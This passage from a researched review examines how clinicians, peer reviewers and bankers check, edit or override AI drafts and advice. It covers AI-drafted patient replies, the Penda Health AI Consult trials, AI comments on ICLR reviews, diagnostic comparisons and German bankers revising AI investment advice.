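Adaptation improved the small models' scores by about a third, but the scores were low to begin with. The best larger model had a precision of 0.20, so a doctor would have to delete about four sentences for every one worth keeping. Such a draft saves effort over writing from scratch only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

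For the bottom row of the table, one doctor and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and Seegmiller and colleagues scored each person's replies as if they were drafts for the other two. The average was only 0.24, slightly below the best AI score. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so a draft can score poorly and still be acceptable.

Agreement was higher on the kinds of things to include, whatever the wording. By that looser measure, one clinician's reply scored 0.62 against another's, and Gemini's drafts scored 0.64. Clinicians still disagreed on some points. For example, some thought telling patients what to do if they got worse was not worth the burden it put on them.

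The clearest difference was that the small models gave answers where clinicians asked questions. Averaged over the three sets, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models with basic instructions. Of those same drafts, 89% offered a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. TADPOLE brought these figures much closer to the clinicians', at 29% for questions about symptoms and 28% for assessments. This difference matters more than the overall score because a reply that explains a symptom before anyone has asked about it may mislead the patient.

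Scores were lower for the replies that clinicians had actually sent than for replies to the partly invented messages. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that real replies draw on knowledge scattered across the record system that the model did not have access to, and that clinicians write them under time pressure, often pasting in standard paragraphs. The first explanation is a case of private information, and better wording in the draft would not make up for the missing knowledge.

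### A study of editing in which nobody edited

Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. Shryock (2026) goes further in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, saying that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. *Writing patient messages with AI*, from Today's Hospitalist, asks whether the drafts save or waste time.

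Seegmiller and colleagues compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, most of them specially for the study. No clinician edited a draft, and the study did not measure time. The hospital was not using AI to answer live messages. The Dartmouth announcement describes timing real edits as future work.

In the announcement, co-author Tim Burdick, a family doctor, also says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. These are useful impressions from someone who answers patients, but the study did not test them.

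Another reason not to convert the scores into minutes is that the method assumes clinicians will keep editing until the draft contains everything they would have written and nothing else. In practice, many clinicians send a draft they find good enough, so the scores probably overestimate how much they edit. The scores also don't measure whether the sentences clinicians leave alone are safe.

### Errors that doctors miss

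Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of safety in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them as needed before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 doctors, and on average a doctor missed two-thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

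Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited.

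A doctor who knew the right spelling or the current guidance could catch the misspelling and the outdated advice by reading the draft. The other two drafts were dangerous because of what they left out. Advice about stomach viruses may be sound for a child who has one, so a doctor could read every sentence and find nothing to correct. To notice the problem, they would have to go back to the parent's message, work out what it might mean and see that the draft omitted the most serious possibility.

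*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, also explains that omissions are so hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions may be common too, since the unadapted Dartmouth models rarely asked about symptoms.

The simulation is only weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. Five doctors caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no error was caught by more than seven. A difference of two doctors could easily be chance. The simulation also had only one example of each type of error, and some examples may have been harder to catch than others regardless of type.

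The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these doctors would have recognised the ketoacidosis without a draft. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the misses, and Biro and colleagues also mention fatigue and the tendency to settle on a reasonable-looking diagnosis.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues point out that people tend to become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and doctors may find it even harder to stay alert in a clinic where flawed drafts are rarer. Better models should make fewer errors, but doctors may be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

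Human review can work well under other conditions. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking such a note can compare it with a recording or their memory of the visit, but a doctor checking a drafted reply has nothing similar to compare it with unless they first decide what they would have said.

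### Writing, editing or telling the model what to change

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery using three methods. They wrote the answer from scratch, edited a GPT-4o draft directly, or told the model what to change without being able to edit the text themselves. With the third method, they then saw a revised version with the changes highlighted. Three different doctors answered each question, one by each method. Two other doctors then rated every answer without knowing how it had been produced.

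| Method | Drafts the doctors changed | Average time per answer | Average time when they changed the draft | Average length (characters) | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | No draft | 52 seconds | No draft | 90 | 14 |
| Direct editing | 24% | 28 seconds | 50 seconds | 335 | 7 |
| Instructed editing | 35% | 46 seconds | 85 seconds | 352 | 5 |

Answers based on a draft scored higher for accuracy and completeness than answers written from scratch, and raters thought them less likely to do harm. Instructed editing was significantly better than direct editing only on harm, though raters rarely judged answers harmful with either method.

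The study does not show whether doctors' edits improve AI answers, because no one rated the unedited drafts. In the direct-editing condition, doctors left 76% of drafts unchanged. The comparison does show that answers based on GPT-4o's drafts were better than what these doctors wrote in under a minute. In a smaller experiment, Tailor and colleagues (2024) compared retina specialists' answers to 21 patient questions with unedited answers from several AI systems and with GPT-4 drafts that an expert had edited. The edited drafts scored higher for quality than both the specialists' answers and the unedited AI answers, as Hu and colleagues report, which is an example of human–AI synergy. For empathy, the unedited answers from one of the AI systems scored highest.

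The times in the ophthalmologists' study help explain the disappointing results in the live trials. Changing a draft directly took doctors about as long as writing an answer from scratch. Judging from the figures, they spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left alone, and all the time saved came from those drafts.

When doctors edited the answers, they mostly made them shorter. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes of wording across the two editing conditions. Several of the corrections were important. GPT-4o had answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and a doctor changed this to yes. Another draft included an instruction to fast for six hours, which is unnecessary under local anaesthetic.

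Many edits adapted general advice to local conditions. Doctors changed prices from dollars to rupees, replaced the name of one surgical technique with the name their patients would know, and told patients to avoid sun and dust. The model could have made some of these changes if its instructions had mentioned India. Other edits depended on knowing the patient. One doctor explained that advice about swimming should differ between city patients, who use pools, and rural patients, who swim in wells.

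The doctors also admitted to leaving in advice that differed from what they would normally give. One usually tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's one week alone because it was "not completely wrong". This may be automation bias, though the study does not establish that two weeks is better advice than one. Another doctor worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think. A third thought that a hospital would want all its surgeons to give the same answer. Unedited drafts would achieve that, even where the shared answer was wrong.

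Each way of editing had problems. In direct editing, doctors found it hard to fit a new sentence into polished text, and nine of the finished answers contained grammatical slips or clumsy phrasing. Instructed editing avoided those slips because the model rewrote the text around each change. Doctors also rated it the least demanding method, and the three who did some of the work on their phones all preferred it to direct editing.

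Instructions took longer, however. Doctors needed an average of 2.6 instructions for each answer they changed, and some needed seven. In five cases the model did something other than what the doctor wanted, such as deleting the second sentence when asked to remove the third. The highlighting helped doctors notice these mistakes, but it would not help them notice something missing from the original draft, since the system can only highlight changes made in response to an instruction.

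Direct editing is probably better for a small correction, because the doctor can see exactly what changed and does not have to check the model's work. Instructing the model suits additions that affect several sentences. Neither method helped much when doctors disagreed with most of a draft, so they deleted it and started again, or typed a whole new answer into the instruction box.

### California's exemption for reviewed replies

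California passed Assembly Bill 3030 in 2024. Since January 2025, the law has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. It exempts messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters, as well as any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed before it goes out. A doctor who checks an AI draft before sending it therefore does not have to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

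There are good reasons to exempt reviewed messages from the disclaimer. A named professional is responsible for each reviewed message, and clinics that want to avoid the disclaimer have an incentive to have someone read every draft. A disclaimer would also do little to help the parent in Biro and colleagues' simulation, who needed to hear that the child might be seriously ill. And telling patients that AI helped write a reply can slightly reduce their satisfaction with it.

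The exemption treats a review as a safeguard regardless of how well it works. All 20 doctors in the simulation reviewed their drafts, but they missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. If these had been real messages in California, the drafts that doctors sent unchanged would have qualified for the exemption along with those they had carefully corrected.

In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, nearly five in every 100 drafts would go out with a dangerous error and no disclaimer. The rate in ordinary practice is probably lower, because clinicians ignore most drafts and presumably ignore bad ones more often, and newer models may do better than GPT-4. But the two studies give no reason to assume it is close to zero.

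Danielle Bitterman, who worked on the cancer study, similarly concludes in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* that human review is essential but not sufficient. Bitterman's reason is that clinicians who come to rely on the models could miss errors that harm patients.

Patients can't easily catch what the reviewer misses. In a trial by Yan and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues' review also covers, patient advisers could not tell whether a human or an AI had written 76% of the messages. Patients who believe their own doctor wrote a reply have little reason to wonder whether it is missing something. A disclaimer might lead a few more people to call the clinic if the advice didn't seem to fit, though none of these studies tested that.

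The exemption relies on staff to read drafts slowly enough to notice what is missing. But among the ophthalmologists, drafts saved time only when doctors left them unchanged, so a clinic that adopts drafting to save time will want its staff to approve drafts quickly.

A clinic could check on this by monitoring how its staff use drafts. Seth Hain, an executive at Epic, says in Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* that someone who sends every draft unedited is using the tool wrongly, as is someone who never uses one. Monitoring would expose the most careless reviewers, but not a doctor who trims every draft for length and still misses the signs of a blood clot. To identify that doctor, a clinic would have to give its reviewers drafts with known errors in a simulation, as Biro and colleagues did, and count how many errors each reviewer catches.

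## Clinicians and peer reviewers who write first and revise after AI comments

Doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients often failed to notice what a draft had left out. One possible remedy is for professionals to write the diagnosis, treatment plan or report first, then decide what to change after an AI system comments on it. They still have the final say, but they are editing their own work instead of the AI's.

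### What the reversed order protects and what it costs

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's comments can't have copied it from the AI. If the AI then raises another possibility, the doctor can compare the two and knows what to recheck. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, on a child who "would have just gone home" if an AI tool had not double-checked her work. Njeri referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

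The main drawback is the time it takes, because the professional has to do all the writing, then read the comments and revise. The AI also usually has only the information the professional has recorded, so if a clinician forgets to ask about a symptom, the AI's comments won't take it into account. And because people tend to give advice less weight than their own estimates, a professional who starts with the wrong answer may stick to it.

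The trials below show what AI comments add to a professional's own work. None of them compared having the professional write first with having the AI write first, so they don't show which order is better.

### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and treats almost every kind of illness. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check these clinicians' records. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

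In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version automatically sends the record so far to the model whenever a clinician finishes one of five parts (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
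|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

Even after a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to limit red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts too often. Penda kept them for problems such as missing vital signs and became more lenient about incomplete medical histories.

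For the study, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have the tool. Between late January and mid-April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it handled 39,579 visits (39,849 in the paper's abstract). The software also ran silently for the second group, which let the researchers see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

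From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in all four areas that the panel rated.

| Area | Relative fall in errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The paper's other figures imply that when clinicians had the tool, raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, down from about 35%, and still found treatment errors in about 49%, down from about 57%.

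Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green, compared with 54% where it was yellow and 68% where it was red. The colours are therefore informative, but a clinician who stopped checking after seeing green would miss many errors. The doctors who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error, and pairs of them agreed only moderately more often than they would have by chance.

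The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. If each visit takes 3.4 minutes longer, clinicians spend about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, though the tool also prevented some errors of other kinds in that time.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

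In the first month, the tool made little difference to clinicians' decisions. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, but both changes could be due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts.

Penda then began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues coached them, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. Clinicians also had to start finishing their notes before the patient left, so that the alerts would come in time. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

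The coaching probably helped, but the study can't separate its effect from other changes. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions in response to complaints.

Scoring clinicians on unresolved alerts also risks rewarding them for clearing alerts even when the alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Ignoring those alerts was presumably right, but it would have counted against the clinician.

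Clinicians seem to have learned from the comments. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which an area's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The first check took place before the tool had commented on that part of the visit. Clinicians may have become better at diagnosis and treatment, or they may have learned to write notes that would pass the tool's checks.

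### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is not a reliable measure of quality either. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

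*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial at the same clinics that used a stricter measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

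These raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, but the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not show that the tool helped patients, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. Hospital admissions and deaths were so rare that detecting a modest difference in either would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

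As in the first study, the clinicians' records were better with the tool. The odds that experts would judge a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. The tool added much less time than in the first study, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, or 716. Only 195 responses fully followed the advice, so the experts must have considered at least 521 of the other 805 unjustified.

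This is strong evidence that clinicians under-rely on the tool, at least when it flags a serious problem. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason clinicians left so much good advice unused.

### When the record improves but the care may not

In both Kenyan studies, experts judged the quality of care from the clinicians' records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. A study in Nigeria avoided this problem by also having a physician examine each patient.

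In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment.

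The health workers revised the prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and the diagnosis for 41%, and said the comments had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

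Three academic doctors reviewed the records of 59 of these patients. The researchers had chosen them because the physicians had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The academic doctors thought the comments had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

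Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known from talking to the patients that more treatment was unlikely to work.

Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether the health workers could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The paper's counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. Writing their own plan first evidently did little to protect them from bad advice.

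The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, since physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. A second language model sorted the suggestions and may have sorted some incorrectly. But the laboratory results were no more encouraging, as only one of the 27 anaemia tests that health workers added because of the comments was positive.

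Health workers could also respond to good advice with a bad edit. In one case, the AI advised a health worker to confirm malaria with a positive test before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria medicine. The patient did have malaria, so the medicine was appropriate, but the revised plan no longer included a test to confirm the diagnosis.

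The AI's suggestions may have been poor partly because the health workers' notes were incomplete. When the researchers replaced those notes with the physicians' descriptions of the same patients, the AI gave better advice about tests, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

### AI comments on peer reviews

Peer reviewers' reports help journals and conferences decide which papers to accept. For its 2025 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, tested giving reviewers AI comments on their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive comments.

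An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for three problems: vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The system did not suggest new criticisms. Separate automated tests blocked any of its comments that were unhelpful or badly formatted. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

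18,946 reviews received comments. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough not to need any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that 89% of the reviewers who revised used at least one suggestion. Across all reviews, reviewers used about 18% of the suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviewers who had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows that reviews usually improved when reviewers took most of the advice. The comparison can't establish how good the typical revision was, or whether reviewers were right to ignore the other suggestions.

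Because the trial assigned reviewers at random, it gives better evidence about the discussion that followed. Authors wrote 6% longer replies when a reviewer had been selected to receive AI comments, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer answers. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. Longer discussions may be more useful, but we can't tell from length alone.

Some revisions came from the reviewer's own thinking. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to the paper's results for one Llama model, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about a newer model and a particular dataset. In another case, the AI offered two sample questions about applying a method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Writing first preserved that reviewer's original criticism, but the AI wrote everything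 that was added. If the AI had instead asked which tasks the reviewer meant, the reviewer would have had to supply the answer.

### Experienced reviewers edited less

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received AI comments on their reviews. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.037). Age, career stage and attitude to AI made no significant difference.

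The finding is tentative because Chen and colleagues tested so many possible links on so few people that one could easily reach significance by chance. The sample was also unusual, as 57% of respondents said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the share in the trial. Recruiting through mailing lists, social media and flyers may have attracted people who had taken more interest in the comments.

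If experienced reviewers do edit less, it may be because their first drafts are better. One respondent who hadn't revised said the original comment was already well organised, and another found the suggestions redundant. But one blamed laziness, and experience can also make people too confident in their first draft. The survey didn't measure the quality of the reviews, so it's unclear whether these reviewers used good judgement or relied too little on the AI.

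### When the AI is more accurate than the professional

Experienced professionals have good reason to ignore many comments from a system less accurate than they are, but less reason as the systems improve. In some diagnostic tests, AI now does much better than doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanies a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. In simulated cases, the system and physicians asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

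The physicians were generalists, but a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. TechCrunch raised this objection, and Park (2026) repeats it in the Korean outlet iNews24. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not measure what happened to patients, though Microsoft plans a hospital study. In a separate *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 also outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this study tested second opinions, not decisions made in real time.

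These comparisons are between physicians and AI, so they do not show how well a physician would do after seeing the AI's diagnosis. But the accuracy figures indicate how much could be gained or lost. If the AI and the physician make errors independently, the results in 100 of the very hard cases would be roughly as follows.

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
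| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

A physician who always keeps their own diagnosis gets 6 cases right that the AI alone gets wrong, but gets 53 wrong that the AI gets right. The gain may be even smaller in practice, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder for physicians too. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives a gain of about 9 cases and a loss of about 42.

A physician who changes the AI's diagnosis only occasionally can still do harm. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong diagnoses that the physician corrects, and *s* the share of its right diagnoses that the physician replaces with wrong ones. The changes improve accuracy only if

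(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*

At 83% accuracy, *r* must be almost five times as large as *s* for the edits not to lower accuracy. A physician who corrects 6 of the AI's 17 errors but spoils 9 of its 83 right answers lowers accuracy from 83% to 80%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, *r* would have to be 19 times as large as *s*, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

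This loss occurs when a physician who sees the AI's answer first replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, or when a physician who writes first keeps a wrong diagnosis after the AI suggests the right one. The second mistake may be easier to make because it requires no action. The experts' review of red alerts in Kenya suggests that the second mistake is common, and a loss of this kind fits the 2024 meta-analysis's results for tasks where the AI was better alone.

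The calculation assumes that the physician knows nothing the AI doesn't. In a simulation, both can ask for the same facts, but in a clinic the physician may be the only one who has felt the patient's abdomen or heard how they described the pain. Before overriding the AI, the physician can add such a finding to the record and run the check again, or order a test that would distinguish between the two diagnoses.

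## Bankers who have the final say over AI investment advice

Clients can ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so a professional's involvement may matter even when it doesn't make the advice more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied how bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks revised an AI system's investment advice and whether customers then followed it.

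The bank was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans to strangers. An investor earns interest if the borrower repays and loses money if the borrower defaults. The researchers used real, completed loans from a lending platform, so they knew whether each borrower had repaid.

### How the bankers changed the advice

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Its predictions were correct for about 73% of loans outside its training data. The system rated each loan's risk on a seven-point scale and recommended investing when that was expected to return more than keeping the money.

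Each of 27 bankers assessed ten loans, drawn from a set of 24. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating (but not its recommendation), and then gave their final advice. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation among two chosen at random. A recommendation was correct if it was for a loan that the borrower repaid or against one that defaulted.

Seeing the AI's rating raised the share of the bankers' recommendations that matched the AI's from about 58% to 70%. Their final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

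The bankers disagreed with the AI on about 81 of their 270 final recommendations. Because the question was yes-or-no, exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. The bankers were 3 points less accurate than the AI overall, which implies that they were right in about 45% of the disagreements. They needed to be right in more than half to improve on the AI, but they had no private information, because they saw only the seven facts that the AI had used.

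### Why the bankers' accuracy is uncertain

In HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), a press release about the study, Cathy Yang says that involving a banker "preserves the quality of advice". The paper limits this claim to its own setting, and even there the evidence is weak. The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between bankers and AI (p = 0.23), but that does not show they were equally accurate. The p-value means that if they were, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in about 23% of such studies.

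The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for accuracy when bankers have the final say, from about 8 percentage points below the AI's to 2 points above it. At the low end, the advice would be right 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

To show that the two are about equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. If the limit were 2 points either way, the interval would have to be less than half its current width, which would take about 170 bankers even if the true difference were zero. More loans would also help, since a different set of 24 might have favoured either side.

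### The same advice under different labels

In the second stage, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches, and the analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers decided whether to invest €100 or keep it, once before seeing any advice and once after. At least one participant in ten would be paid according to one of their decisions.

Yang and colleagues randomly assigned customers to advice labelled as coming from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received identical advice, but the "banker" label omitted the AI's role.

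Customers in the joint group were told that their advice came from one banker, but it was the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed each loan, about 11 on average. Taking the most common answer tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so this advice may have been better than a typical banker's. It was also inconsistent for two loans, which it rated "high risk" but still recommended as investments. The AI had rated both as low or very low risk. One of them defaulted, so the bankers had apparently noticed a real danger without changing their recommendation.

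The joint advice differed from the AI's recommendation on only two of the ten loans. The bankers corrected a mistake on one and introduced a mistake on the other, so both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten.

The effect of the label is easiest to see in the four loans for which the AI advice and the joint advice gave the same rating and recommendation.

| Label on the advice | Decisions that matched the advice before customers saw it | Decisions that matched it afterwards |
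|---|---|---|
| AI | 69% | 68% |
| Banker working with an AI | 66% | 79% |

Advice from the AI did not change decisions overall, while the same advice from a banker working with the AI changed a substantial number of them. After adjusting for differences between customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that labeling the advice as joint raised agreement with it by 15.5 percentage points. The calculation includes all ten loans but gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. Where the groups received different advice, it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the advice, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the same four loans.

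For loans rated riskier than "moderate", the joint label raised agreement by 21.3 points. For the others, the estimate was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance. The margins of error overlap widely, so the label may not matter more for risky loans. Only two of the four shared loans were rated risky, and the advice on both was not to invest. The result therefore suggests customers are more willing to heed a warning when it comes from a banker, but it doesn't show that a banker could more easily talk them into a risky investment.

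Customers followed advice with the joint label 5.4 points less than advice with the "banker" label, but this too could be chance. Across all three groups and all ten loans, 52% of customers' first decisions and 67% of their final ones matched the advice.

The labels differed in more than the adviser's name. Both banker labels, but not the AI label, included an assurance that the banker's commission gave the banker no reason to mislead customers. This may explain part of the gap.

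Other research suggests that people do not always disregard financial advice from an AI. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees either a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated pension portfolio. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over into participants' final choices. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports that people did not prefer a human adviser to an automated one, though they rated the human slightly more dependable.

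### What the customers earned

Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 44.92% higher under the joint label than under the AI label. This figure overstates the gain in euros because they analysed the logarithm of the payoff plus one. On that scale, the difference between ending with €0 and €100 is almost seven times the difference between €100 and €200.

Suppose that in 8 of every 100 decisions, a customer keeps the €100 instead of putting it into a loan that defaults. The average payoff rises by €8, or about 7% of the study's average of €111. The logarithmic calculation turns this into a gain of about 45%. If the researchers had measured payoffs in cents, it would have been about 109%. The reported increase seems to come mainly from cases like these, since the payoff effect appeared only for the riskier loans, and both risky loans with shared advice defaulted.

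Also, both groups in the comparison received advice. Across all three groups, customers averaged €115 on the decisions they made before seeing any advice and €111 on those they made afterwards. The AI and the bankers both advised against a loan that would have turned €100 into €231, and both recommended one that defaulted. Based on the loan terms, a customer who followed every AI recommendation would have averaged about €107, and one who followed all the joint advice would have averaged about €111.

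With only ten loans, one default can change these averages considerably, so they are not a fair test of the advice in general. But they show that customers can earn more when advice is labeled as a banker's than when it is labeled as an AI's, without earning more than they would have on their own.

### Comfort or belief in better advice

Customers might follow a banker's advice because they think it is more accurate, or because they feel more comfortable relying on a person. They did not follow advice labelled as coming from both a banker and an AI more than advice from a banker alone, so they were probably not attracted by the combined abilities of the two.

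Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German speakers and included 87 of them in the analysis. Participants saw the same ten loans and received the same joint advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a banker who had used one. The two descriptions were of similar length, and both groups were told that the advice was right about 70% of the time.

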